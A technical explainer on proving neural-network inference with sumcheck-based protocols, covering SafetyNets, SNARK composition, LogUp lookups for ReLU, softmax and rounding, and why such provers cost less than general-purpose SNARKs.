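Classifying a batch of inputs with a neural network resembles the computation that the chip designers needed, because it is mostly arithmetic and repeats the same steps for every input. In SafetyNets (2017), Ghodsi and colleagues applied Thaler's protocol for matrix products to such networks. To their knowledge, SafetyNets was the first system to verify the execution of deep neural networks on an untrusted cloud. The client and the server both know the weights. One proof covers all the outputs, so a single wrong one makes the client reject the whole batch.

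### Which networks it accepts

SafetyNets can prove only additions and multiplications in a finite field, which restricts the network in three ways:

- Each hidden layer squares its values. The more common activation functions, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, are not polynomials.
- Pooling layers, which shrink an image by merging neighbouring values, have to add the values up. Taking the largest value requires comparisons, and averaging requires division.
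- Inputs, weights and all intermediate values have to be integers between −(p − 1)/2 and (p − 1)/2, where p is 2^61 − 1 or 2^127 − 1.

The last layer can still use softmax, because the server sends the softmax's inputs and the client computes the softmax itself. This adds no traffic, since the inputs take up the same space as the outputs.

The developer trains the network in floating point. The slope of x² grows without limit, which can make training unstable, so Ghodsi and colleagues had to cap the size of the gradients.

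One reviewer of Ghodsi and colleagues' paper called the restrictions "severe" but accepted that they did little harm in the experiments. Another considered the work a fairly direct application of known techniques, and saw its main contribution as the observation that running such a network on many inputs involves only matrix products and squarings, both of which have efficient interactive proofs.

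### From the output back to the input

For a batch of b inputs, the values in each layer form a table with one row per unit and one column per input. Let Z be a layer's table before squaring and Y the table after it. The proof alternates between two sumchecks:

1. The server sends the last layer's Z. The client draws a random point and evaluates Z̃ there.
2. A sumcheck for the matrix product reduces this to a claim about the weights and a claim about Ỹ in the layer before. The client checks the first claim by evaluating W̃ itself.
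3. A sumcheck for the squaring reduces the claim about Ỹ to a claim about that layer's Z̃.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until only a claim about the network's input remains, which the client checks itself.

The squaring step uses the equation

Ỹ(s, r) = Σ_{j,k} eq(s, j) · eq(r, k) · Z̃(j, k)²

where j runs over the units, k over the inputs in the batch, and eq is the equality polynomial. Without eq the formula would be wrong. Suppose a layer has two units, with the values 3 and 5 for a single input. Then Z̃(t) = 3 + 2t, and the extension of the squares 9 and 25 is 9 + 16t. At s = 2, the square of Z̃ is 49 but the extension of the squares is 41. The equality polynomial eq(2, j) = 3j − 1 gives the two squares the weights −1 and 2, and −9 + 50 is indeed 41.

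To prove the claim of 41, the server sends (3t − 1)(3 + 2t)² = −9 + 15t + 32t² + 12t³. Its values at 0 and 1 are −9 and 50, which sum to 41. The client draws t = 3, where the polynomial equals 648. The client computes eq(2, 3) = 8 itself, and the server states that Z̃(3) = 9. Since 8 · 9² = 648, the client accepts and continues with the claim Z̃(3) = 9. Stating −9 would also have passed this check, because it has the same square, but the server would then have had to prove a false claim in the next matrix sumcheck.

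Each step leaves one claim about one table, so the client never has to merge claims. For a squaring, the server's work is proportional to the table's size, and the client's to the logarithm of that size. Ghodsi and colleagues use another sum for the biases, the constants that a unit adds to its weighted sum. The client could more simply evaluate the extension of the list of biases at the current point and subtract the result.

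Ghodsi and colleagues' formulas for traffic count 4 field elements for each round of a matrix sumcheck and 5 for each round of a squaring, including the client's challenge. Their largest network has four weight matrices and three squarings. With a batch of 2,048, each matrix sumcheck has 11 rounds and each squaring has 22, for a total of 176 + 330 = 506 elements. At 16 bytes each, that is 8,096 bytes, in line with the paper's figure of less than 8 kilobytes. The random starting point and the values the server sends between sumchecks add a few hundred bytes. If the client instead checked every layer separately, the server would have to send all three hidden tables, or about 197 megabytes.

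### Accuracy of the integer networks

Ghodsi and colleagues tested three tasks. Two used handwritten digits, from the standard MNIST collection and from a harder version with random backgrounds. For these they trained a network with two convolutional layers, of 16 and 32 filters, and one fully connected layer. The third task was to recognise speech sounds in the TIMIT recordings, using a network with 1,845 inputs, three hidden layers of 2,000 units and 183 outputs. Before conversion to integers, the networks with squaring activations were about as accurate as the same networks with ReLU, and their training error fell faster.

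After conversion, the test error was 0.63% on MNIST, 4.67% on MNIST with random backgrounds and 25.7% on TIMIT. The MNIST result matches the 99.4% accuracy in the paper's abstract. For TIMIT, the abstract gives an accuracy of 75.22%, but a 25.7% error means 74.3%. The higher figure may be the network's accuracy before rounding, though the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The abstract also calls both results state of the art, which is somewhat overstated. Ghodsi and colleagues cite lower errors of 0.45% on MNIST, from a network with an activation that SafetyNets doesn't support, and 18.5% on TIMIT, from nine networks whose outputs are averaged. They suggest that a client could verify the nine networks separately and average their outputs itself.

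### Why deeper networks don't fit

Suppose the inputs are scaled by α and the weights by β. Larger factors lose less precision, but the factors multiply with each layer because the protocol cannot divide and round between layers. After the first matrix product, every value is scaled by αβ. Squaring makes the factor α²β², the next product makes it α²β³, and another squaring and product make it α⁴β⁷ at the output.

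On the digits with random backgrounds, setting both factors to 4 gave a validation error of 18.8%, and the largest value in the network was 4 × 10^8. Setting both to 16 reduced the error to 3.6% and raised the largest value to 1.3 × 10^15. Setting both to 64 left the error at 3.6% but raised the largest value to 5.6 × 10^21, which exceeds the limit of about 1.15 × 10^18 for the field with p = 2^61 − 1. Ghodsi and colleagues chose 16 for both.

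The formula implies that doubling the input factor multiplies the largest value by about 2^4, and doubling the weight factor multiplies it by 2^7. The paper's table has these reversed, so its labels for α and β are probably swapped. This doesn't affect the choice of 16 for both factors.

With a third hidden layer, the combined factor is α⁸β¹⁵, or 2^92 if α and β are both 16, which is why the speech network needed the larger prime. A fourth hidden layer would bring it to 2^188, too large for either prime. Smaller factors or a larger prime would allow another layer or two, but each squaring roughly doubles the number of bits. A network with dozens of layers therefore needs proofs of rounding so that it can scale its values down after every layer.

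### How much time did it save?

Ghodsi and colleagues measured running times for the speech network on a laptop processor, with batches of 256 to 2,048 inputs. Checking the proof was 8 to 82 times faster than running the network, and generating the proof added about 5% to the server's running time.

The client saves time only by batching. For every batch, it has to read all 12 million weights to evaluate their extensions, while 256 inputs and their outputs total only half a million numbers. Its time therefore barely depends on the batch size, and the saving grows roughly in proportion to the batch. By extrapolation, verifying a batch of about 32 inputs would take the client as long as running the network on them itself.

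Both results also depend on the baseline. Ghodsi and colleagues compared the proof with running the arithmetic-circuit version of the network on the same processor, so the baseline also used slow modular arithmetic. An ordinary server would run the network in floating point with an optimised library. Tramèr and Boneh gave a figure of about 13 inputs per second for the speech network under SafetyNets, compared with over 3,500 per second in their SGX enclave, which is itself a slow environment.

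At 13 inputs per second, the proof's 5% share of the time is almost 4 milliseconds per input. That is more than ten times as long as the enclave took to compute the whole network without a proof, which was less than 0.3 milliseconds. The client saves no time either. The notebook takes about 158 seconds for a batch of 2,048, so a client that is 82 times faster needs about 2 seconds, while the enclave could process the batch in 0.6 seconds. These comparisons are rough because the notebook was slower than the desktop machine with the enclave, but the hardware probably explains only a small part of the roughly 270-fold difference in speed.

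The 5% is still informative about the protocol, because the server needed little more field arithmetic to prove the network's computation than to run it. Earlier circuit-based provers did hundreds of times more work than the computation required. A faster implementation of the field arithmetic would speed up both the network and the proof.

A reviewer of SafetyNets suggested a simpler alternative, having the client test the network on a few labelled examples. The reviewer had read the paper as a proposal for verifying training, where such a test would work well. The test doesn't help a client that wants correct answers to its own inputs, because the server could run the right network on the test examples and a smaller one on everything else.

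### A soundness bound that is too cautious

Ghodsi and colleagues bound the soundness error by 3b(n₀ + … + n_L)/p, where b is the batch size, n₀ is the number of inputs to the network, and the other terms are the numbers of units in its layers. For the speech network with a batch of 2,048 inputs, the numerator is about 49 million. With p = 2^61 − 1, the bound is about 2^-35, consistent with the paper's statement that the error is always below 2^-30.

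The general sumcheck bound of vd/p, which the paper also states, is much tighter. A matrix sumcheck in this network has 11 variables of degree 2 and adds 22/p, and a squaring has 22 variables of degree 3 and adds 66/p. The random point at the start adds 19/p. With four matrix products and three squarings, a cheating server's chance of success is at most 305/p, or about 2^-53 for the smaller prime. The paper's bound is valid but about 160,000 times larger, because it uses the number of entries in each table where the number of variables is enough.

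### Putting the sumcheck verifier inside a SNARK

Two of the restrictions seemed impractical to Chabanne, Keuffer and Molva (2017), in *Embedded Proofs for Verifiable Neural Networks*. The server can't use ReLU, and it has to show the client its weights, which few companies would do after paying to train a model. A general-purpose SNARK, a short non-interactive argument for any computation written as a circuit, avoids both problems, but proving large matrix products with it takes far too long. Chabanne and colleagues therefore combined the two:

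1. The server computes each matrix product T = WX and proves it with sumcheck, using hashes as challenges.
2. It builds a circuit that runs the sumcheck verifier on these proofs and computes the ReLU steps directly.
3. It proves with the SNARK that the circuit accepts, and sends the client only this proof and the network's output.

The client receives one short proof that anyone can check, and the weights can stay private. The challenges can't be secret, because the server runs the sumcheck verifier. The hash function has to be simple, because the circuit recomputes every challenge. SHA-256, a standard choice, takes about 27,000 multiplication gates to process one block. Chabanne and colleagues instead use a function by Miklós Ajtai, which multiplies the bits of the message by a fixed public matrix. This takes a few thousand gates.

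A circuit that computes the product of two n-by-n matrices directly needs n³ + n² multiplication gates. Chabanne and colleagues count about 18n² log n, plus some 4,600 log n mostly for hashes, for a circuit that verifies a sumcheck instead. At n = 64 the verifier's circuit is larger (470,000 gates compared with 266,000). The two are about equal at n = 128, and at n = 1,024 the verifier's circuit is less than a fifth as large (189 million gates compared with 1.07 billion). Nearly all of the verifier's gates evaluate the extensions of the three matrices, so the SNARK still has to process every weight.

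Keuffer, Molva and Chabanne, in *Efficient Proof Composition for Verifiable Computation*, built the system with a newer SNARK. For the product of two 256 by 256 matrices, proving took 43 seconds, compared with 698 for the SNARK alone. At 512 by 512, the SNARK alone ran out of memory on a machine with 16 GB, while the combined system took 168 seconds, of which the sumcheck proof took 1.5 and the SNARK took the rest. For a small network with a 128 by 128 and a 64 by 64 weight matrix, ReLU and max pooling, proving took 67 seconds, compared with 150 for the SNARK alone. The gain is smaller because both versions prove ReLU and pooling in the same way.

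However, the published protocol has a serious flaw: the client sends the random point for the first check together with the input, before the server has committed to any product. The server can then choose a wrong product whose extension has the right value at that point. In the running example, the true Z = [[19,22],[43,50]] has the value 100 at the point (2, 3), and so does the false table [[22,24],[43,50]]. An honest sumcheck then proves that the value is 100, and the circuit accepts the false table. The server can falsify the network's final output in the same way.

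The protocol computes the first sumcheck challenge from this point alone, so the server also knows that challenge before sending its first polynomial. Keuffer and colleagues' argument that the whole protocol is sound because its parts are therefore fails, since sumcheck is sound only if each challenge comes after the message it tests. To repair the protocol, the server would have to derive the point from a hash of the input and the claimed product, and the first challenge from a hash that also includes the first polynomial. The circuit would then also have to hash every entry of the product.

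When the weights are private, a proof is meaningful only if the server has first committed to them, as Tramèr and Boneh point out. Otherwise the server could pick new weights for every request and still prove each answer correct.

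## How are ReLU, softmax and rounding proved?

SafetyNets did without ReLU and rounding. A modern network needs both, and language models also need exponentials and square roots.

ReLU, softmax and rounding are not low-degree polynomials. For example, let the field elements modulo 101 represent the integers from −50 to 50. ReLU is zero at 51 of them, and a nonzero polynomial with 51 roots has degree at least 51. With p = 2^61 − 1, the degree would be at least 2^60, so the server couldn't write down one round's message. Rounding has the same problem, because x/2 minus its rounded value is zero for every even x, which is about half the field.

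The server therefore supplies extra values, like the help values in Allspice, that make the result easy to check. A large network needs billions of these values, so in newer systems the server commits to them instead of sending them to the verifier.

### Splitting a value into bits

The older method, which zkCNN uses, is to commit to the bits of each value. Suppose x lies between −8 and 7. The server commits to four numbers b₃, b₂, b₁ and b₀, and the verifier requires that

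- bᵢ(1 − bᵢ) = 0 for each of them,
- x = −8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀, and
- y = (1 − b₃)(4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀).

For x = −3 the bits are 1, 1, 0, 1, since −8 + 4 + 1 = −3. The first factor of y is then zero, so y = 0. For x = 6 the bits are 0, 1, 1, 0 and y = 6.

The first constraint has only the roots 0 and 1, because a quadratic has at most two roots. The sixteen possible bit patterns give sixteen different values of x modulo 101, so x determines the bits, which determine y. To get a positive output for x = −3, a server would need b₃ = 0, and the other three bits would have to represent −3, which is 98 modulo 101, but they can represent at most 7.

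The field has to be large enough to avoid wraparound. The numbers 5 and −8 are equal modulo 13, so a server could present the input 5 as −8 and claim that its ReLU is 0.

A zerocheck checks that each constraint holds for every activation in a layer. The verifier draws a random point τ, and the prover uses sumcheck to show that the violations, each multiplied by eq(τ, j), add up to zero. Here eq is the equality polynomial and j runs over the activations. The weighted sum is the multilinear extension of the table of violations, evaluated at τ, so if any violation is nonzero, the sum is almost certainly nonzero too. Without the weights, nonzero violations could cancel.

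The same bits also prove rounding. To divide by 16 and round down, the server drops the four lowest bits from the formula for y, and to round to the nearest integer it first adds 8. To prove max pooling, the server claims a maximum m, and the bits of m − a for each input a show that no input is larger. The product of all these differences must also be zero, which shows that m is one of the inputs.

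With these methods, Liu and colleagues produced a 341-kilobyte proof for VGG16, which the verifier checked in 59.3 milliseconds. But the server has to commit to a lot of data. If the sums in a matrix product lie between −2^29 and 2^29, each activation takes 30 committed bits. The VGG16 layer from the section on convolutions has 802,816 outputs, so it needs about 24 million committed bits, while its filters have 295,000 weights.

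### Looking values up in a table

In a lookup argument, the server instead proves that each of its values appears in a public table of allowed values. To prove that a number is between 0 and 2^k − 1, it looks the number up in a table of those integers. To prove that y is the output of an activation function on input x, it looks up the pair (x, y) in a table of all correct pairs. This works the same way for ReLU and for smooth curves like SiLU, the activation in Qwen2.5, as long as the table is not too long.

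LogUp, which Ulrich Haböck introduced in 2022, reduces the question to a comparison of two sums of fractions. If the server looks up a₁, …, a_N in a table T, then all of them appear in T exactly when

Σᵢ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σ_v m(v)/(Z − v)

for some numbers m(v), where v runs over the table and both sides are functions of Z. An honest server uses the multiplicities, meaning that m(v) counts how often v was looked up.

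For the table {0, 1, 2, 3} and the lookups 2, 0, 2, 3, the multiplicities are 1, 0, 2, 1. At Z = 10, the left side is 1/8 + 1/10 + 1/8 + 1/7. Modulo 101, the inverses of 8, 10 and 7 are 38, 91 and 29, so the sum is 196, which reduces to 95. The right side is 1/10 + 0/9 + 2/8 + 1/7, which is also 95.

If the server looks up 5 instead of the second 2, the left side grows without limit as Z approaches 5, while the right side can do so only near 0, 1, 2 and 3, so no choice of multiplicities makes the two functions equal. Clearing the denominators leaves a polynomial of degree at most 7, so the two sides agree for at most 7 of the 97 values of Z outside the table. In a field of realistic size, the chance of picking such a Z at random is negligible.

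The server has to commit to the multiplicities before the verifier draws Z. At Z = 10 the false left side is 37. A server that already knew Z could claim multiplicities of 1, 22, 1 and 1, which also give 37, and pass the check.

For a pair (x, y), the verifier draws another random number β, and both sides replace the pair with x + βy. A wrong pair matches any given row of the table for at most one value of β. Solberg uses rows of up to seven entries, with a separate random number for each entry after the first. Powers of a single number would also work, with slightly weaker soundness.

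To prove that y = ReLU(x), it is enough to show that y and y − x both lie in the range of non-negative numbers and that y(y − x) = 0. The last condition makes y either 0 or x, and the two range checks ensure that it is the larger of the two. This works for 24-bit inputs without a table of every (x, y) pair, which would have 16 million rows.

### Adding the fractions with GKR

Sumcheck can't add fractions directly, so in the first version of LogUp the server also committed to the value of every fraction and proved each one correct. Each column of lookups therefore required another committed column of the same length.

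Papini and Haböck (2023), in *Improving logarithmic derivative lookups using GKR*, removed these columns. They keep each fraction as a pair of numerator and denominator and add two of them without dividing:

(n₀, q₀) + (n₁, q₁) = (n₀q₁ + n₁q₀, q₀q₁)

In the example, the four lookups start as (1, 8), (1, 10), (1, 8) and (1, 7). Adding these as fractions, two at a time, gives (18, 80) and (15, 56), and adding those gives (2208, 4480), or (87, 36) modulo 101. The table side starts as (1, 10), (0, 9), (2, 8) and (1, 7) and ends at (60, 91). The two fractions are equal because 87 · 91 and 60 · 36 are both 39 modulo 101. The verifier also has to check that neither denominator is zero, because the pair (0, 0) would pass this test against any fraction.

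These additions form a binary tree, the regular wiring that GKR handles most easily. Each layer has a table of numerators and a table of denominators, and one sumcheck with a random coefficient covers both. At the bottom of the tree, the verifier holds a claim about the multilinear extension of the values the server looked up. If those values came from a matrix product, the matrix sumcheck from the earlier sections proves this claim, so the server doesn't have to commit to them. The lookup argument adds only one column, the list of multiplicities.

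The server does more arithmetic in exchange. Papini and Haböck count 43 multiplications and 29 additions per lookup, compared with 19 and 16 for the older version. But committing to one number with elliptic curves takes as much work as several hundred multiplications. They expected their version to be at least ten times faster overall with such commitments, and two to ten times faster with commitments based on error-correcting codes. They based these forecasts on operation counts in what they call an informal note, and left the formal security analysis for later.

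With LogUp, a typical rounding step takes one committed value and two lookups, instead of about 30 committed bits. To divide a by 2^k and round, the server commits to the result c and looks up

a + 2^(k−1) − 2^k · c

in the range from 0 to 2^k − 1. For a = 1,003 and k = 4, the correct result is 63, and the expression equals 3. For 62 it would be 19 and for 64 it would be −13, and neither is in the range from 0 to 15. The second lookup puts a limit on the size of c.

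### Softmax and normalisation as table steps

According to Solberg, zkLLM (2024) uses sumchecks for arithmetic on tensors (arrays with any number of dimensions), a lookup argument called tlookup for the other operations, and a dedicated protocol for attention. A lookup treats all of a tensor's entries as one long list, so a single lookup table and one set of multiplicities can cover a whole layer. The lookup ends with a claim about the tensor's extension, which the next sumcheck can start from.

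Accounts differ on how much zkLLM proves. Solberg says it covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, while Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues say in *DeepProve* (2026) that it covers only specific components, such as softmax. Their own system also uses sumcheck and lookups, and they say it covers every operator in GPT-2 and Gemma 3, two small language models.

Sable breaks softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all of them, into these steps:

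1. Find the largest score M in the row.
2. For each score s, look up the exponential of −(M − s), multiplied by 1,024 and rounded.
3. Add up these integers to get the denominator D, and use them to weight the values that attention combines.
4. Look up the reciprocal of D, multiply the weighted sum by it, and round.

Suppose three scores lie 0, 1 and 2 units below the maximum. The table gives 1,024, 377 and 139, which sum to D = 1,540. If attention combines the values 10, 20 and 40, the weighted sum is 23,340. Dividing by D gives 15.16, which rounds to 15.

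D can be as large as 2^30, so a table of every possible reciprocal would be far too long. The server instead scales D by a power of two so that it lies between 2^15 and 2^16, and looks up the reciprocal of the scaled number. Here 1,540 · 32 = 49,280, and the table entry for 49,280 is 2^32/49,280, rounded to 87,154. The final rounding accounts for the factor of 32 by dividing by 2^27 instead of 2^32, and 23,340 · 87,154 / 2^27 is again 15.16.

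The steps with sums need only sumchecks, including the weighted sum in step 3, which is a matrix product. For step 1, the server commits to the position of the largest score and to a copy of the key vector there (the list of numbers compared with the current token to get the score). A lookup proves that the copy is genuine, and a sumcheck proves that M was computed from it, so M is a real score. The exponential table has rows only for differences from 0 to 2^23 − 1, so a server that chose a smaller score as M would get a negative difference, which has no row.

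Most of the lookups come from step 2. For a sequence of 16,384 tokens, each of the 40 attention heads in each of Qwen2.5-32B's 64 layers processes about 134 million scores, since a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. That makes about 3.4 × 10^11 exponentials, roughly half of all the lookups in the proof.

The exponential table has 8.4 million rows. A prover with less memory could write the difference as 4,096a + b and multiply the exponentials for the two parts. One table of 2,048 rows and one of 4,096 would then be enough, but each score would need one more lookup and one more rounding step.

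Normalisation, which rescales a vector by its root mean square, works similarly. A sumcheck proves the sum of squares. The server scales this sum by an even power of two, whose square root is also a power of two, and looks up the reciprocal square root of the result in a table of 49,152 rows. For a sum of 1,000,000, the server divides by 16 and looks up 62,500, whose square root is 250. A later rounding step accounts for the remaining factor of 4.

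If the model always picks the most likely next token, its last step compares scores across the whole vocabulary. The server uses one range lookup per vocabulary entry to prove that no other token has a higher score, which takes 152,064 lookups for each generated token.

Fewer rounding steps mean fewer lookups. Sable rounds the output of the query, key and value matrices only once, directly to 8-bit numbers. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a system for GPT-2, presents a technique called constraint fusion, which is also meant to make the non-linear layers easier to prove.

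### Relations that hold only modulo p

The rounding check needs a limit on the size of c, the server's claimed result. Suppose a server working modulo 101 divides 40 by 2. The check requires 41 − 2c to be 0 or 1. The correct result, c = 20, gives 1. But c = 71 gives 41 − 142 = −101, which is 0 modulo 101, so without the limit the server could claim that half of 40 is 71.

Systems that work modulo a prime p of about 255 bits, including zkLLM and zkGPT, mostly avoid such problems, but Sable's prime, 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, is only about four times as large as the biggest sums in its matrix products. Solberg's rule is to keep both sides of every equation below p for all values that pass the lookups, so that an equation that holds modulo p also holds for the integers.

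Some cases of wraparound modulo p are hard to spot. In the normalisation step, small sums of squares have to be multiplied by a power of two instead of divided. The product 130,050 · 2^14 exceeds p by 32,767, so without another lookup a server could treat a sum of 130,050 as if it were about 2, making the rescaled vector about 255 times too large. Sable prevents this by allowing the multiplication only for sums below 2^16.

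Solberg also splits some sums. The weighted sum in softmax runs over all earlier tokens, so it grows with the length of the text. Sable divides it into blocks of 4,096 tokens, keeping each block's sum below 2^29, then rounds the block sums and adds them together.

Each of these checks must also accept exactly one output. If two outputs passed, the server could choose between them, and neither would count as false.

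### Too many lookups

LogUp has its own problem with small primes. If a server looks up the same wrong value a exactly p times, the left side of the identity contains p copies of 1/(Z − a), which sum to p/(Z − a). This is zero modulo p whatever Z is, so the wrong value disappears from the identity. For example, modulo 101, the check would not detect a server that looked up 5 in the table {0, 1, 2, 3} exactly 101 times.

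Drawing Z from a larger extension field doesn't help, since adding p copies of any element still gives zero there. The number of lookups therefore has to stay below p. This is never a concern for a 255-bit prime, but Sable needs more than 300p lookups for 16,384 tokens, where p is its own prime. A cheating server could repeat one wrong row p times, about two billion, and the added terms would sum to zero.

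Sable divides the lookups into chunks of at most 2^30, about half of p, and commits to separate multiplicities for each chunk. At this length there are at least 650 chunks, and one GKR proof over the table covers them all.

Others have changed the argument itself. Eagen and Haböck (2024) avoid the limit by redefining how the identity counts repeated values, and their method also works for the fraction tree. Soukhanov (2025), in *Logup*, presents a variant for small tables that doesn't have the overflow problem. It is for lookups by position, where the server has to show that a value is the table's entry at a given index, and it doesn't require committing to an extra list the same length as the list of indices.

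### Proving approximate arithmetic directly

All of these methods prove an exact statement about an integer model that only approximates the original network. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) instead modifies the protocol to prove that a sum is approximately equal to a claimed value H, and the prover and verifier can both compute with rounded real or complex numbers.

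The rounds are the same as in the ordinary sumcheck, except that the verifier accepts small differences. In the first round it checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) is within a tolerance δ of the claimed sum, and the tolerance halves in every later round. The challenges come from a fixed set of points, either evenly spaced between 0 and 1 or on the unit circle of the complex plane.

In the exact protocol, a false claim becomes true only if the challenge hits one of a few points, but here the server can shrink its error round by round. If the claimed sum is wrong by Δ, the server can send a polynomial that differs from the correct one by (Δ/2)(2t − 1)². This difference is Δ/2 at both 0 and 1, so the first check passes exactly. If the challenge falls between 0.45 and 0.55, which happens one time in ten, the remaining error is at most Δ/200. The server can then do the same in the next round.

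Bitan and colleagues limit this progress with inequalities from approximation theory. If a low-degree polynomial is large somewhere on an interval, it can be tiny only on a small part of it. For v variables, degree d and a set S of challenge points, they bound the soundness error at roughly

vd/|S| + 2^v · ((v + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/c)

where c is about 2d for complex numbers and 3d for real ones. The first term is the ordinary sumcheck bound. The second depends on how large the error Δ is compared with the tolerance, so the verifier is likely to catch large errors and may miss small ones.

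This bound is weak for the sums that matter in neural networks. The sumcheck for a product of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices has 12 variables of degree 2. Even with complex numbers, the second term falls to one half only when Δ is about 2^56 times the tolerance. The tolerance must itself be thousands of times larger than the rounding error of a single operation, or an honest server would fail the check. Double-precision numbers have only 53 significant bits, so the computation would need higher precision. Bitan and colleagues note that software can extend the precision of floating-point hardware with a moderate increase in running time.

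Replacing the verifier's challenges with hashes makes cheating even easier, because the server can retry each round until it gets a favourable challenge, without losing its progress from earlier rounds. In the example above, it would need about ten attempts per round, so after 12 rounds and some 120 hashes it would have shrunk the error by a factor of 10^24 relative to the tolerance. Bitan and colleagues give a cheating strategy that makes this kind of gradual progress and comes close to their bound for the non-interactive case, so a tighter analysis would not improve that bound much.

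They leave the use of their protocol inside GKR to future work, and their one worked application is a proof about inner products of vectors secret-shared among several parties. A protocol for a whole network would still need a way to handle ReLU and softmax, because the approximate sumcheck, like the exact one, requires low-degree polynomials. It would also have to limit the combined effect of the permitted errors across all layers, as with a tolerance in Freivalds' check.

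## Why can these provers cost less than general-purpose SNARKs?

A general-purpose SNARK can prove a whole neural network once someone has written the network as a circuit, without a special protocol for matrix products. However, its prover usually takes much longer than a sumcheck-based prover, mainly because it has to commit to far more data.

### A committed value for every gate

The prover of a general-purpose SNARK commits to the values inside the circuit and then proves that each gate's output is correct for its inputs. The schoolbook product of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes 4,096³ (about 6.9 × 10^10) multiplications, and the prover must commit to the result of each one. In some systems, the prover also commits to values for the additions.

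A prover that uses Thaler's identity never commits to these products. It commits to at most the 3 · 4,096², or 5.0 × 10^7, entries of W, Y and Z. The general-purpose prover commits to about 1,365 times as many numbers. The ratio is n/3, so it grows with the size of the matrices.

In a network, the sumcheck prover often doesn't need to commit to Y and Z either, because the chain of claims connects them to the steps before and after. It commits to the weights once, when the model is released, and in every proof it commits to the auxiliary values for rounding, softmax and other non-linear steps. For 16,384 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg's prover commits to about 6 × 10^11 values, while the matrix products take about 6 × 10^14 multiplications. That is again about one committed value per thousand multiplications, but here almost all of the committed values are for the non-linear steps.

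### Why committing takes so much work

An elliptic-curve commitment multiplies each value by its own fixed point on the curve and sums the results. Multiplying one point by a 256-bit number takes about 3,000 field multiplications. Provers reduce this with Pippenger's method, which cuts each number into pieces of, say, 16 bits and adds the points that share a piece before multiplying. For a million values, this leaves about 16 point additions per value, plus some work shared across all the values. Each addition takes about 11 field multiplications, so committing to one value takes roughly 200. Folding, by comparison, takes one multiplication per pair of table entries.

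Small values need less work. An 8-bit weight has only one nonzero piece, so it takes one point addition instead of 16.

Other commitments use hash functions. The prover lengthens the list of values with an error-correcting code and hashes the result into a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose root fixes everything below it. According to *zkPHIRE* (2025), a design for a proving chip, these commitments take less computation but lead to larger proofs. a16z crypto's *Boosting Lasso+Jolt through faster commitments* describes a scheme of this kind in which the prover's work depends roughly on the number of bits in each value, so small values can also help here.

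Solberg's system, Sable, uses hash-based commitments over a small field. Solberg estimates that committing to one element takes about 2.3 × 10^-10 seconds on an H100, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, committing to the result of every multiplication in the 16,384-token run would take about 39 hours, and the values would fill 2.4 petabytes at four bytes each. Sable's complete proof took less than seven minutes on a GPU that Solberg rates as roughly equal to an H100.

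### Thaler's argument for sumcheck

Thaler (2025), in *Sum-check Is All You Need*, divides a SNARK prover's work into committing to data and proving that the committed data is valid. He argues that the fastest SNARKs use sumcheck to reduce both. The survey has "opinionated" in its subtitle, and Thaler helped design Jolt, which relies on sumcheck throughout.

Several techniques in the survey also apply to neural networks. The prover never commits to a virtual polynomial, such as the extension of Z in a matrix product, because a sumcheck can turn any claim about it into claims about other polynomials. Small-value preservation keeps the prover's numbers small for as long as possible, which Dao and colleagues do by postponing folding. In a sparse sumcheck, the prover's time depends on the number of nonzero terms. Batch evaluation arguments prove many evaluations of one function together, which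 is similar to proving a network's table lookups.

Thaler's argument is about SNARKs in general, and many general-purpose ones already use sumcheck. One of them, *Hobbit*, has a prover whose running time is proportional to the size of the circuit. Provers that rely on the number-theoretic transform, a Fourier transform over a finite field, need an extra factor of log N for a circuit of N gates, as *zkPHIRE* points out. The large saving comes from proving a matrix product without a circuit, because even a prover without the log N factor has to process 6.9 × 10^10 gates if the circuit directly multiplies two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices.

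In the clearest like-for-like test, Keuffer and colleagues made proving about 16 times faster for 256 by 256 matrices by adding sumcheck to a SNARK. Their protocol is unsound, and the extra hashing needed to repair it would reduce this gain.

### Running Freivalds' check inside a circuit

The factor of 1,365 assumes that the general-purpose circuit recomputes the product. It can run Freivalds' check instead:

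1. The prover commits to W, Y and Z.
2. A hash of the commitments determines the random vector r.
3. The circuit computes Yr, W(Yr) and Zr, and checks that the last two are equal.

The three matrix-vector products take 3n² multiplications, or 50 million for n = 4,096. If each multiplication also adds its result to a running sum, the prover commits to 50 million running sums and the 50 million matrix entries, twice as many values as the sumcheck prover commits to.

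Solberg names two compilers, ZKML and ezkl, that translate models into circuits for Halo2, a general-purpose SNARK. Such a compiler can use Freivalds' check if the proof system lets the prover commit in two stages, fixing the claimed product Z before learning the random vector r. The check needs a much smaller circuit than the sumcheck verifier that Chabanne and colleagues put inside a SNARK. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, they counted about 189 million gates for the sumcheck verifier, while Freivalds' check takes about 3 million.

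Some of the gap remains because the circuit's prover must commit to running sums, which are large numbers. The entries of W and Y have 8 bits and those of Z have at most 27, so committing to all three matrices takes about 4n² point additions with Pippenger's method and 16-bit pieces. The running sums contain the random entries of r, so they fill the whole 256-bit field and take another 48n². By this estimate, the circuit needs 13 times as many point additions as the sumcheck prover, which computes similar blended values but never commits to them. For Qwen2.5-32B, the circuit would also need 31 billion new running sums in every proof, one for each weight.

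### Most of the remaining work is non-linear

With either method, most of the proving work is in the rounding, softmax and activation steps, not the matrix products. Sable makes about 7 × 10^11 lookups for 16,384 tokens. Papini and Haböck count 43 field multiplications per lookup, which gives a total of about 3 × 10^13. Blending the tables for all the matrix products takes fewer than 10^12, so proving those products faster would hardly change Sable's running time.

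General-purpose SNARKs can also use lookups, so sumcheck's advantage in these steps is smaller. It comes mainly from committing to less data, because with GKR the prover doesn't have to commit to LogUp's fractions, which are full-size field elements.

The non-linear steps also make a more accurate model slower to prove. Solberg estimates that using 12 bits instead of 8 for attention's queries and keys would remove 37% of the perplexity gap between the integer model and the original. But the prover would have to round every score before looking up its exponential. By Solberg's cost model, proving would take 1.30 times as long for 4,096 tokens and 1.68 times as long for 16,384.

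### Where the time goes in measured provers

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) measured six provers and divided their running time into categories such as commitment, sumcheck and lookup. Five of the provers use sumcheck or GKR. The sixth, ZKTorch, combines elliptic-curve commitments with a method for merging many proofs into one.

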